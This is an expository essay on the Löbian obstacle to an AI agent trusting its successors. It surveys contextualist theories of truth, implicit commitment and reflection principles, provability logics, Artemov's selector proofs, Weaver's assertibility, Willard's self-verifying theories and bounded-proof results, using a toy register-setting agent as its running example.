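An agent's designer decides whether a variable can take the place of an index. If the designer doesn't allow this, the agent can write neither the Superliar nor the general claim "for every context c, everything S_c proves is true in some larger context." A designer who does allow it has to specify which contexts the variable covers, and the general claim will cover only those.

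### Theorems that express nothing

In *Can The Classical Logician Avoid The Revenge Paradoxes?*, Bacon (2014) raises a problem that does not depend on quantifying over contexts. Many solutions to the Liar keep classical logic and divide sentences into healthy ones, which obey the truth schema, and diseased ones, which might not. Let R be the sentence "if R is healthy, then R is not true."

1. Suppose that R is healthy. Then R is true if and only if R holds.
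2. Suppose also that R is true. Then R holds, and since R is healthy, R is not true. This is a contradiction, so if R is healthy, it is not true.
3. The conclusion of line 2 is R itself, so we have proved R.
4. If R were healthy, it would then be true, by lines 1 and 3. Line 2 rules this out, so R is not healthy.

A theory that allows this reasoning proves both R and that R is diseased. Adding a rule that every theorem is healthy makes the theory inconsistent. Bacon concludes that any such solution must give up some classical logic or arithmetic, allow healthy sentences that break the truth schema, or have theorems that are diseased by its own standards.

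In Murzi and Rossi's theory, a sentence is healthy in c if it expresses a proposition in c. R is then a theorem of S_c that expresses no proposition in c. They accept this because the Liar for c is already such a theorem, and they argue that Bacon has not shown what is wrong with the result. R and the Liar for c both express true propositions in a larger context.

Bacon quotes the philosopher Graham Priest's worry about theories that let us assert untrue sentences. If assertion no longer aims at truth, it is unclear why we should assert anything. An agent has other uses for a theorem, such as deriving further theorems and choosing actions. The Liar for c can serve as a premise in S_c like any other theorem, since the rules of logic don't require sentences to express propositions. But if the agent's task were to fill a log with sentences that are true in its own context, it would fail if it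 copied in its theorems, because they include the Liar for c. It could avoid this particular mistake, because it can also prove that the Liar for c is not true in c.

Suppose a parent in context 2 approves a successor in context 1 by proving that S₁ is consistent. S₂ does not prove that this theorem expresses a proposition in context 2, because we can interpret S₂ so that only the theorems of S₁ do. CTS, UN and C-REF all hold on this interpretation, but S₁ does not prove its own consistency, so the statement that S₁ is consistent expresses no proposition in context 2.

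The parent should act directly on its theorem that S₁ is consistent, without first trying to prove that the theorem is true. If it could act only on sentences that it can prove true in its own context, it could not use this theorem. Acting on theorems directly is safe for claims about the registers, provided that the theory is sound, because the task depends on the numbers and not on whether a sentence about them expresses a proposition.

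Murzi and Rossi's reply also assumes there is always a larger context. In a chain that starts in context 3, no agent reasons in context 4, so none can show that the Liar for context 3 ever expresses anything.

### The dispute over absolute generality

Contextualists take a side in a wider dispute when they reply to the Superliar. *Absolutists* hold that we can sometimes speak about absolutely everything, and *relativists* hold that we never can. Parsons and Glanzberg are relativists.

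Relativists usually argue from paradoxes. Glanzberg uses one by Timothy Williamson, an absolutist. An interpretation of a language settles which things a predicate, say "P", applies to. Among all the things there are, some are not interpretations on which "P" applies to the interpretation itself. It seems there should be an interpretation on which "P" applies to exactly those things. But on that interpretation, "P" applies to the interpretation itself if and only if it does not. Glanzberg concludes that the interpretation was not among "all the things" we started with, so they were not absolutely everything. Williamson concludes instead that an interpretation is not a thing, so a quantifier can range over all things without including it.

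*Bicontextualism for Truth and Sets* (Schmitt 2025) reviews the case for absolutism, including Williamson's argument about claims such as "every donkey is mulish." A relativist can make this claim about a limited range of things, but the range has to include every donkey. To say that it does, the relativist seems to need a quantifier not limited to that range. The designer has the same problem with "every successor is sound." The claim is useful only if its range includes every successor, and an agent confined to that range cannot say whether it does.

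Relativism is also hard to state. "No quantifier ranges over absolutely everything" seems to use "absolutely everything" in the sense it rules out, and "no quantifier ranges over absolutely every context" seems to have the same problem. Schmitt thinks relativists' most promising options are to state their view schematically or to introduce an operator, similar to "necessarily", that means roughly "however far we extend the range." They have to treat this operator as basic, because explaining it in terms of all possible extensions would require the quantifier they reject.

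Neither device gets around Löb's theorem. As with C-REF, a parent can consistently apply the general claim only to theories that leave out part of its own theory, whether it states the claim with a quantifier, a schema or an operator.

### Bicontextualism

Rossi proposes a compromise called *bicontextualism*, which lets some sentences be about absolutely everything and gives the others a limited range. Rossi sorts them with Kripke's step-by-step construction of the true sentences. If the construction settles whether a sentence is true, the sentence is unproblematic and can have an unlimited range. "Everything is self-identical" is unproblematic, so it can be about absolutely everything. The Liar is problematic because the construction never settles whether it is true. Its truth value depends on a series of growing contexts, as in Glanzberg's theory. Calling an unproblematic truth "true" does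 not require a larger context.

The Superliar is problematic too, so Rossi gives it a limited range. Rossi answers the objection that it is plainly about every context by saying that a sentence's interpretation, not just its wording, determines what it is about. Rossi admits that this limits what we can express, but argues that every theory of truth has some limit of this kind.

We can apply Rossi's test to general claims about a theory. For example, "Every arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic proves is true" is unproblematic because, for each sentence, the construction settles either that Peano arithmetic does not prove it or that it is true. A parent could therefore state this claim without restricting its range.

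The result is different for a theory that uses classical logic and has its own truth predicate. Such a theory proves "the Liar is true or the Liar is not true." The construction settles neither half of this sentence, so it doesn't settle the whole. It therefore never settles the claim that everything the theory proves is true. This claim is problematic, so its range has to be limited. With a limited range, it is false in the theory's own context, because some of the theorems become true only in the next one. The designer's statement about all contexts also can't be expressed as a single sentence in Rossi's formal languages, because they have a separate truth predicate for each level and no place for a variable ranging over levels.

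Whether a sentence is problematic can also depend on contingent facts. Suppose a parent writes, "Everything my successor writes in the log is true." If the successor writes only sums and products, the claim is unproblematic. If it writes, "What my parent wrote is not true," the claim becomes problematic. So a parent that cannot predict its successor's entries may not know which interpretation its own claim will have. The designer could prevent this by allowing only arithmetic in the log.

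A parent must be able to prove a claim to use it, even if the claim is unproblematic. Rossi's construction, like Glanzberg's, does not supply a theory to reason in, so an agent still needs axioms. Rossi shows that the construction satisfies KF, a set of axioms by Solomon Feferman. An agent that adopts KF, with induction for formulas that contain the truth predicate, can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. It can then approve a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, but not one that uses KF, so the successor's theory is again weaker than the parent's.

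Schmitt extends bicontextualism to set theory and to higher-order languages, which can quantify over properties as well as things. Schmitt agrees with the relativists that truth and sets form hierarchies, but argues that their conclusion about quantifiers depends on treating a quantifier's range as an object, such as a set. If the range is just the things themselves, there is no extra object to leave out. A designer could then state claims about absolutely all sets.

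Higher-order languages can describe the whole numbers so precisely that every sentence of arithmetic either follows from the description or conflicts with it. But no set of rules that a computer can check captures everything that follows from the description. An agent that reasons by proof may therefore be unable to reach the truths that its successor's soundness depends on, and it would still face Löb's theorem.

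## Relying on soundness without proving it

None of these ways of stating a general claim lets the parent prove it, but the parent might not need a proof. People use Peano arithmetic to check sums without first proving that the theory is sound. A proof within Peano arithmetic would not reassure them, since an inconsistent theory also proves its own soundness. If the parent already relies on its own theory without proving it sound, perhaps it can rely on its successor's proofs in the same way.

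### Rogers's proposal

In the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers (2021) argued that soundness is something an agent believes about its logic and need not be a theorem. The symbols of a formal theory mean nothing by themselves. An agent needs a *semantic map*, which links formulas to things in its surroundings, and its reasoning is sound only if its theorems are true under that map. Rogers's example is a chess program whose rules omit castling. It can make every deduction correctly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Suppose, similarly, that the second register is faulty and stores double whatever the agent writes. The agent's proof that 2 × 6 = 12 is correct, but the registers now hold 2 and 12, whose product is 24.

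Any agent that acts on its own proofs therefore already believes, in effect, that its map is sound. Rogers compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, the problem that no purely logical argument shows that our inferences will hold in the world. The agent can only test the belief by experience and revise its logic or its map when something goes wrong. It has no reason to apply the belief only to proofs it found itself. Rogers concludes that the agent should accept a proof in its logic from any source, and can leave the search for proofs to a successor with more computing power.

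Löb's theorem causes a different problem from the faulty register. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* describes the surroundings of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent as fully known, deterministic and closed, so the agent's map has no such fault, yet the obstacle remains. Rogers also argued that a logic cannot state its own soundness, because the map lies outside everything the map covers, but later corrected this, saying that an agent's concepts could include some semantic maps, though not all. In the register example, T can state what the parent needs, □Good(3, 5) → Good(3, 5), without mentioning a map, but T can't prove it.

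### Demski's replies

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency* and *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments. Demski first considered an agent that writes the belief down by adding "T is sound" to T, which gives it a stronger theory, T⁺. As with C-REF, the agent can then trust agents that use T, but not agents that share its new belief.

Rogers had written that adding the belief as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent, but accepted Demski's correction that the danger comes from a belief that also covers the enlarged theory.

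If the belief is not an axiom, it has to affect the agent in some other way. An agent that merely has a semantic map proves the same theorems as before and so rejects the same successors. Demski asked repeatedly for the design of an agent that behaves differently. Rogers eventually suggested that parent and successor could both have the larger theory T⁺ but accept only proofs in T. The successor's other beliefs would then not matter, even if they were inconsistent, as long as it produced only valid proofs in T.

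Demski replied that an agent can already accept a proof it has in hand, and that the obstacle concerns proofs it has not seen. If only the successor has to act on proofs in T, it has had a "frontal lobotomy", since it reasons in a weaker theory than its parent. If the parent also has to act on proofs in T, it cannot show in T that building the successor is safe, so the original obstacle returns.

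The two also disagreed about what trust is. Demski distinguished an agent's beliefs, which it explicitly endorses, from its *aliefs*, which guide its actions whether or not it endorses them. An agent built on T alieves T but can endorse only weaker theories. For Demski, trusting another agent means willingly relying on it for critical tasks, which requires endorsing its aliefs. Rogers replied that a definition of trust must be bad if it implies that an agent cannot trust itself. Rogers defined trust as covering only the proofs another agent produces. Ensuring that the agent acts acceptably on those proofs was, for Rogers, a separate problem. Demski would consider the obstacle overcome only when the parent can decide to delegate.

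Rogers disputed only the relevance of the theorems in the 2013 paper, and promised a more formal account. Demski later asked whether that account had appeared, and conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Demski noted that the 2013 paper claims only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle. The thread ends without a new agent design.

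### What accepting a theory commits us to

Logicians had discussed a similar idea long before. *Reflecting and unfolding* (Cantini, 2021) traces it to Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, which Solomon Feferman took up in the 1960s. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, even though the theory does not prove it. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) quotes Feferman's description of larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory." As *Reflecting on believability* explains, some philosophers think that accepting a theory obliges us to accept such further statements, while others think it only entitles us to.

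Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the commitment from two modest principles. The first is that if a fast procedure verifiably converts every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then accepting the second theory brings all the commitments of the first. The second is that if a weak theory of arithmetic can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms, then accepting those axioms commits us to "for every n, A(n)". Either principle could hold by itself without adding anything to Peano arithmetic. Together, they give the following argument for any formula A:

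1. For any numbers p and n, Peano arithmetic proves "if p codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)", because a finite calculation settles whether p codes such a proof.
2. Add all these sentences to Peano arithmetic as axioms. Since they were already theorems, we can convert any proof in the new theory into a proof in the old one.
3. By the second principle, the new theory commits us to "for all p and n, if p codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)".
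4. By the first principle, Peano arithmetic already commits us to the same statement.

This is a reflection principle for Peano arithmetic, in the form that covers all numbers at once. The argument goes from each instance to the general claim, a step unavailable in Peano arithmetic here. Łełyk and Nicolai also apply it repeatedly, so accepting a theory leads to the same hierarchy of ever stronger theories that Turing and Feferman studied.

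Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues from certainty instead. Any reason to doubt a theorem is also a reason to doubt the axioms it follows from. So if we have no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of T, we have no mathematical reason to doubt that everything provable in T holds. Brauer adds the condition that we must recognize the description of T as a description of axioms we accept. Likewise, a parent that reads its successor's code has to recognize that the program listing the successor's axioms lists the parent's own axioms.

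These arguments are about people. A program that searches for proofs in T does not act on its implicit commitments unless a designer programs it to. It may also use T only as an instrument. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* compares the commitments of those who use a theory this way with those of people who accept it as a foundation.

### Entitlement to a reflection principle

In *Hypatia's silence*, Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021) defend the weaker reading of the thesis. They use Crispin Wright's idea that we can be *entitled* to rely on an assumption without evidence for it. This requires that we have no sufficient reason to think the assumption untrue, and that any attempt to justify it would require further assumptions that are no more secure. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* gives the example of someone using a microscope, who is entitled to rely on their eyesight.

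Fischer and colleagues argue that if we are justified in accepting a theory, we are entitled to add a reflection principle for it. We are then justified in accepting the enlarged theory too, so we can repeat the step. Their imaginary mathematician, Hypatia, starts with a weak theory of arithmetic and a truth predicate. She becomes justified, by repeated reflection, in accepting what Feferman called predicative analysis, a theory of sets of numbers that is much stronger than Peano arithmetic.

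Hypatia's truth predicate obeys the truth schema even for the Liar, so she has to give up some classical logic for sentences that contain "true". Her arithmetic remains classical, so an agent like her could still check the registers. Fischer and colleagues accept the weaker logic because well-known classical theories of truth conflict with reflection. For example, one version of KF has an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true. This version becomes inconsistent if we merely add that every theorem of classical logic is true.

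They also answer Glanzberg's objection that if Hypatia asserts only what her theory proves to be true, she cannot assert a reflection principle for that theory, because the theory does not prove it. They reply that she need not treat her current theory as the only source of truths. Glanzberg takes the step to a reflection principle as a sign that truth forms a hierarchy, but they argue that someone who rejects the hierarchy can take the same step. If they are right, an agent doesn't need contexts to move from a theory to its reflection principle. It may not need a truth predicate either. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* objects that Hypatia could have reached the same theorems of arithmetic by reflecting on Peano arithmetic directly.

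Halbach warns that accepting a consistent theory can commit us to a contradiction. Let N be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, N is consistent. But N proves its own inconsistency, so adding the statement that N is consistent produces a contradiction. Limiting the thesis to sound theories is not enough to exclude such cases, because Halbach requires that anyone who accepts a theory be able to tell whether the thesis applies to it.

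Halbach also doubts that entitlement can replace a proof of soundness, since people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of logic. Horsten is cautious about how far entitlement extends. In *On Reflection* (2021), he analyzes how someone can come to know that a theory is consistent, but he does not claim that a similar process leads to stronger reflection principles.

### Two action rules for the registers

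To use any of this, a designer has to decide what the parent's program checks before it acts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent checks the outcome, so it needs a reflection principle before it can build a successor. Neither Rogers nor Demski wrote out an alternative, so the two rules below are not theirs.

A tempting rule is that an action is acceptable if T proves it is acceptable. Let OK(a, b) be the sentence "either (a, b) is a good setting, or T proves OK(a, b)". This sentence refers to itself, but the diagonal lemma guarantees that it exists. The agent writes any setting that T proves to be OK.

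1. T proves □OK(3, 5) → OK(3, 5), because this follows from the definition.
2. So T proves OK(3, 5), by Löb's theorem.

The agent writes 3 and 5 and loses 1,000 dollars. OK(3, 5) is true just because T proves it, so T has not proved anything false. The rule fails because "acceptable" no longer depends on the registers.

A better rule checks the successor's procedure. Call a program *careful* if it meets two conditions:

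- It writes a setting only if T proves that the setting is good.
- It builds another program only if T proves that the other program is careful.

The diagonal lemma also allows this definition. Suppose the parent searches for proofs in T and acts only when it finds one of these two kinds. T can then prove from the parent's code that the parent is careful. The parent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, or a copy with a faster multiplication routine, and the chain of successors need not end. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because being careful depends on what T proves, not on whether those theorems are true.

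For the same reason, T cannot show that a careful program never writes 3 and 5. Someone who believes that T is sound can show this from outside:

1. The first program in the chain is careful.
2. If a careful program builds another, T proves that the new program is careful. Since T is sound, the new program is careful.
3. So every program in the chain is careful.
4. If one of them writes a setting, T proves that the setting is good. Since T is sound, it is good.

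This rule makes part of Rogers's proposal work. The parent relies on T without proving it sound, and approves a successor that does the same. But Demski was right that the agent's design has to change, since the parent no longer requires a proof that building the successor will have a good outcome. It relies on its successor the way people rely on calculators, and the designer, rather than the parent, has the reason for thinking this is safe.

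The designer also has to be right that T is 1-consistent, meaning that whenever T proves that a proof exists, one does. Suppose the agents instead use Halbach's theory N, which proves its own inconsistency. N then proves that N proves everything, and therefore that every program is careful, including one that writes 3 and 5. The parent will approve that program. But N never proves that 3 and 5 is a good setting, so the parent would not have written it itself. Horsten's argument supports only an entitlement to believe that T is consistent, which would not be enough to rule this out.

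As it stands, the rule lets the parent build a successor that searches for proofs in T, but doesn't let it act on a report from a server that has already found one. The designer can fix this by also letting agents write a setting when T proves that T proves it good. If T is sound, this change allows only settings that T already proves good.

The rule also keeps every agent from acting on anything beyond T. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic will never accept Goodstein's theorem, and it cannot approve the kind of successor Hypatia would want, one that acts on proofs in a stronger theory. The designer could instead let each agent build a successor that uses the next theory in the hierarchy, and define "careful" separately for each level. The contexts would then grow along the chain, as they do in the Liar argument, because the parent no longer has to prove that its successor's theory is sound.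 The designer would have to believe that every theory in the hierarchy is sound, which is the kind of belief Fischer and colleagues think we can be entitled to.

The button remains a problem. Suppose each agent may wait if T proves that the next agent is careful, where a careful agent either presses the button or waits on the same condition. Every agent can prove that a copy of itself is careful, so all of them may wait, and none ever has to press the button. This can happen without any agent proving anything false, because the rule doesn't require the task to get done. The designer would have to add something like a counter that falls each time an agent waits.

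## What provability logic offers instead

A parent that follows the rule about careful programs reasons about what T proves without assuming that T's theorems are true. Provability logic studies this kind of reasoning. It uses neither contexts nor a truth predicate. Logicians in this field and related ones have found several ways to require less than a full reflection principle.

### The logic GL

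GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has letters for sentences, the usual connectives and a box that means "T proves that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two axioms beyond ordinary propositional logic:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The two rules are to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A from a theorem A. The second axiom is Löb's theorem in a form that T itself can prove. The third derivability condition, □A → □□A, follows from these axioms.

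In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for Peano arithmetic, meaning that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. The same logic holds for many other theories, so a designer can't avoid Löb's theorem by choosing different axioms of similar or greater strength.

We can picture GL with a set of worlds and arrows from some worlds to others. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows point to. If every world had an arrow to itself, □A → A would be true everywhere. GL doesn't allow such arrows, because following one repeatedly would make an endless path, and GL allows no endless paths.

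An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL. Another can remove self-reference from a definition if the defined sentence occurs only inside boxes. The rule that made a setting acceptable if it was good or if T proved it acceptable has this form. The second algorithm reduces "acceptable" to a sentence that is always true, so a designer could have found the flaw mechanically. Rules that quantify over programs, like the one about careful programs, are harder to check. No program can list all the valid principles of provability logic with quantifiers.

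### Numbered boxes and context indices

In 1986 Giorgi Japaridze introduced a logic now called GLP, which has a box, written [n], for each natural number n. [0] is provability in Peano arithmetic. On the usual reading today, [1] is provability in Peano arithmetic plus every true sentence of the form "for every n, …" whose instances a finite calculation can settle. Higher numbers add true sentences with more layers of "for every" and "there is". Japaridze's own reading used the ω-rule, which infers "for every n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1) and so on. *Münchhausen provability* (2019) reports that the true-sentence reading has better properties.

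Let ⟨n⟩A mean that level n does not refute A. GLP contains the axioms of GL for each box and principles that connect the boxes, including:

- [m]A → [n]A, if m is at most n.
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A, if m is less than n.

The first resembles the principle EXT, which carries theorems up to larger contexts. The second lets a higher level prove that A is consistent with a lower level whenever it is, much as a larger context can endorse a smaller one. Each box taken alone obeys GL, as *Topological interpretations of provability logic* (2012) notes, so Löb's theorem applies at every level.

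A number in GLP measures how complicated a claim can be before we stop trusting proofs of it. Let ⊤ be a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. Then ⟨0⟩⊤ means that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is enough for the registers, and ⟨1⟩⊤ means that it is 1-consistent, which we need for "someone will press the button." A context index, by contrast, counts how many times an agent has repeated the step of trusting a theory. If each context adds only the statement that the previous theory is consistent, S₃ is Peano arithmetic plus ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤.

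One step up in GLP is worth any finite number of these contexts:

1. Suppose ⟨1⟩⊤.
2. Then ⟨0⟩⊤, because whatever level 0 proves, level 1 proves too.
3. So [1]⟨0⟩⊤, by the second principle.
4. So ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤, from lines 1 and 3.
5. So ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤, for the same reason as in line 2.

Repeating lines 3 to 5 adds as many diamonds as we like. An agent that accepts the 1-consistency of Peano arithmetic can therefore approve a successor in context 1,000,000 of this series.

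No agent can reason at level 1, because no program can list all the true sentences that level 1 uses as axioms. An agent with an ordinary theory can use GLP to keep track of kinds of soundness. *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013) explains that some GLP formulas correspond to iterated reflection principles. A designer could use these formulas to label approvals more precisely than a context index does, but the labels do not add any trust beyond what the theory already provides.

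### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs replaces □A with t:A, where t names a particular proof of A. It accepts t:A → A for every t. T already has this guarantee for each individual proof, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, uses this idea to define what it means to prove an infinite series of sentences. A *selector proof* consists of a program that produces a proof in T of the nth sentence when given n, and a single proof in T that the program always succeeds. Let the nth sentence be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic." Artemov's program handles a given proof D as follows:

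1. Find a limit on the complexity of the formulas in D.
2. Construct a truth predicate for formulas up to that limit. Tarski's theorem rules out only a predicate that covers every formula.
3. Prove that the axioms in D are true in this sense and that each rule leads from truths to truths. So every line of D is true in this sense.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, it is not a line of D.

Peano arithmetic can verify that this works for every D. The method resembles Burge's in that both use an index for "true" that is high enough for the case at hand. Unlike Burge's, it stays within one theory, and its index depends only on the complexity of the formulas.

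*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Gödel's theorem still shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the single sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1." Artemov argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency because it fails in some unintended interpretations of arithmetic. These interpretations contain extra "numbers" that are larger than all the ordinary ones and do not code real proofs.

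A much simpler selector also works, however. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it writes out that calculation as a proof. If so, it derives the required sentence from the contradiction. T can verify that this selector always succeeds, even if T is inconsistent. Artemov calls such selectors "gerrymandered" and requires a genuine mathematical argument behind the program. He defends this requirement by arguing that the standard view needs a similar judgment, since Peano arithmetic proves a contrived consistency sentence due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser. This is a fair defense in a debate about what consistency means, but a designer can't easily program a proof checker to recognize a genuine argument.

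Whatever consistency means, the parent in the register task needs a claim about every setting its successor might write. A designer who agrees with Artemov could relax this requirement by letting an agent build a program if the agent has a selector proof of the series "the program has not led to a bad setting by step n." *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that when a finite calculation can settle each sentence in a series, T has a selector proof of the series exactly when T proves the general claim from the assumption that T is consistent. The new rule therefore lets the parent assume that T is consistent when it approves a successor.

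The parent can now approve a successor that uses T to set the registers itself. But if the successor may build agents under the same rule, it too will assume that T is consistent. To show that the successor's approvals are safe, the parent would have to know that T plus "T is consistent" is consistent. Gadsby shows that T has no selector proof of this, and that selecting proofs about other selected proofs does not help. The rule extends trust by only one generation, so it fails the tests on endless tiling and on approving an exact copy.

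Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of the series of instances of Goodstein's theorem but does not prove the theorem itself. Selectors also save little work with outside provers, because if a server sends a program that computes its proof, the agent has to run the program before it can use the result. The button raises no new problem. "Someone will press it" is a single sentence, not a series, so the first agent presses it at once.

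Gadsby also proves that if all the selected proofs use the same finite set of axioms, Peano arithmetic proves the general claim outright. A parent that uses Peano arithmetic can therefore trust a successor that uses only the first million axioms of that theory. As in the register chain, the successor's theory is weaker than the parent's.

### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver's 2013 paper is a direct response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. It extends a theory of arithmetic with a predicate, Assertible(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification. The justification need not be a proof in any particular formal theory. Among the axioms are:

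- Capture: A → Assertible(A).
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible if and only if A(n) is assertible for every n.
- Jump: every other axiom of the theory is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, called *release*, which is Assertible(A) → A. Release would vouch for every justification, including those that rely on release. The theory also does without the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for sentences that contain the new predicate. To see why release has to go, let L be the sentence "L is not assertible":

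1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false.
2. With release, if L were assertible, L would hold, which contradicts line 1. So L is not assertible.
3. Line 2 is L itself, which contradicts line 1.

Without release, the argument stops at line 1. Excluded middle would cause similar trouble, because the theory could then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) presents a later system that lets a reasoner infer A after proving Assertible(A), but still excludes the conditional Assertible(A) → A.

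The theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The jump axiom establishes that the other axioms are assertible, capture does the same for the jump axiom, and the rules of proof preserve assertibility. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, Assertible(A) permits it too. If a server running the agent's own theory reports a proof of Good(2, 6), the agent concludes that Good(2, 6) is assertible and writes 2 and 6 without needing to see the proof, so it fully passes the test on outside provers. If the agent proves that every A(n) has a proof, it can also conclude that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible and act on that.

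This is trust in the sense of reliance, and Weaver shows that it is safe if the original theory of arithmetic is sound. The enlarged theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the agent never writes 3 and 5. Consistency is not enough, because if we start from Halbach's theory N, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

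Building a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent must vouch for all the successor's decisions in advance. Suppose the successor acts only if it proves that its action will make "the goal is reached" assertible. The parent can conclude only that it is assertible that "the goal is reached" is assertible, which adds a layer of assertibility. A parent that accepts nine layers can therefore build a successor that must prove eight, and so on. All these agents use the same theory, which improves on C-REF, but the chain is finite and no agent can approve an exact copy of itself. If they face the button, the agent with no layers left has to press it. Weaver also suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. That agent is equivalent to the server, but it can't replace its parent.

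For an endless chain, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent accepts κ₁ layers, the second κ₂, and the third κ₃. No whole numbers satisfy all these equations, but a single proof can use only finitely many of them, so the equations do not make arithmetic inconsistent. Weaver assumes that the earlier safety result still holds when we add assertibility to this theory. It does not, by an argument that Weaver does not consider:

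1. For each number m, the theory proves κ₁ ≥ m from the first m equations.
2. The theory can verify line 1 for all m at once. So it proves that, for every m, "κ₁ ≥ m" is assertible.
3. So "for every m, κ₁ ≥ m" is assertible, by the axiom about general claims.
4. The theory also proves that no number is at least as large as every number. By capture, this is assertible too.
5. So 0 = 1 is assertible.

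If 0 = 1 is assertible, so is every other statement, with as many layers as the first agent requires. It could justify writing 3 and 5. The axiom that lets the agent infer the general claim from its instances is incompatible with a number larger than every ordinary number. Parametric polymorphism avoids this problem because its κ could be any whole number, including 0.

In the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (MIRI, 2014), Weaver preferred parametric polymorphism to the other available approaches. He also felt that the current description of the problem was missing something essential.

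### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard took a more drastic approach and constructed theories that prove their own consistency, for certain kinds of proof. They avoid Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by assuming less about numbers. A function is *total* if it has a value for every input, and some of these theories treat addition as total but not multiplication. Those theories can still verify that 2 × 6 = 12, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

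The lack of total multiplication matters because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, while squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. Proofs about proofs have enormous Gödel numbers, and a theory without total multiplication may be unable to show that the numbers it needs exist.

The exceptions are narrow. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, reports that two of them disappear if we also assume that multiplication is total. Both concern *semantic tableaux*, a proof method that breaks sentences into their parts. Another exception disappears if the theory may apply its rule for inferring B from A and A → B to sentences as complex as "for every n, there is an m such that …", the form of Goodstein's theorem. However, one of Willard's theories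 can accept an idealized version of a computer's floating-point multiplication as total.

A theory like this seems to offer what a parent needs to approve an exact copy of itself. But the parent also has to show that a successor that proved Good(3, 5) would be inconsistent. This requires combining a proof of Good(3, 5) with a proof of its negation, and these theories restrict how proofs can be combined. The designer therefore has to check that the kind of consistency the theory proves covers this case. To approve a whole chain, the parent must also show that if any later agent writes a bad setting, the theory can prove that the agent writes it. After a long run, that proof might be too large for the theory to show that it exists.

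So Willard's theories could pass the tests on endless tiling and an agent's own program only for tasks simple enough to avoid both difficulties. The same restrictions apply to reports from outside provers. Moving from each instance to the general claim is harder than in Peano arithmetic, because these theories prove fewer general claims. The first agent presses the button, because consistency alone gives it no reason to wait.

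### Limits on the length of proofs

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, so it might not affect real agents, which have limited time and memory. Let □ₖA mean that T has a proof of A with at most k characters. For any fixed k, T can prove □ₖA → A, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Artemov's method suggests a way to avoid checking them one by one, since one of his limited truth predicates can cover every formula in a proof of that length. A parent can therefore approve a successor that never uses proofs longer than, say, a million characters. But this approval requires a proof that gets longer as k increases, and a parent with the same limit might be unable to complete it.

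A designer would prefer one argument that works for every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that such an argument brings back the obstacle. Suppose T proves, in a single statement about all k, that p(k) holds whenever p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, T then proves p(k) for every k beyond some point. For proof systems that make checking easy, Critch expects that f only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k.

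For example, suppose every agent with limit k trusts only successors whose limit is the square root of k. An agent that can use proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ characters would then trust only successors limited to 10⁵⁰. If T could justify even this seemingly very cautious policy for all k at once, it would prove Good(3, 5). Limits on proof length therefore help only if the designer fixes them in advance.

Critch also applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Critch's FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. The theorem shows that two copies of FairBot can cooperate, though they might seem bound to wait for each other until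 they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them initially got it wrong.

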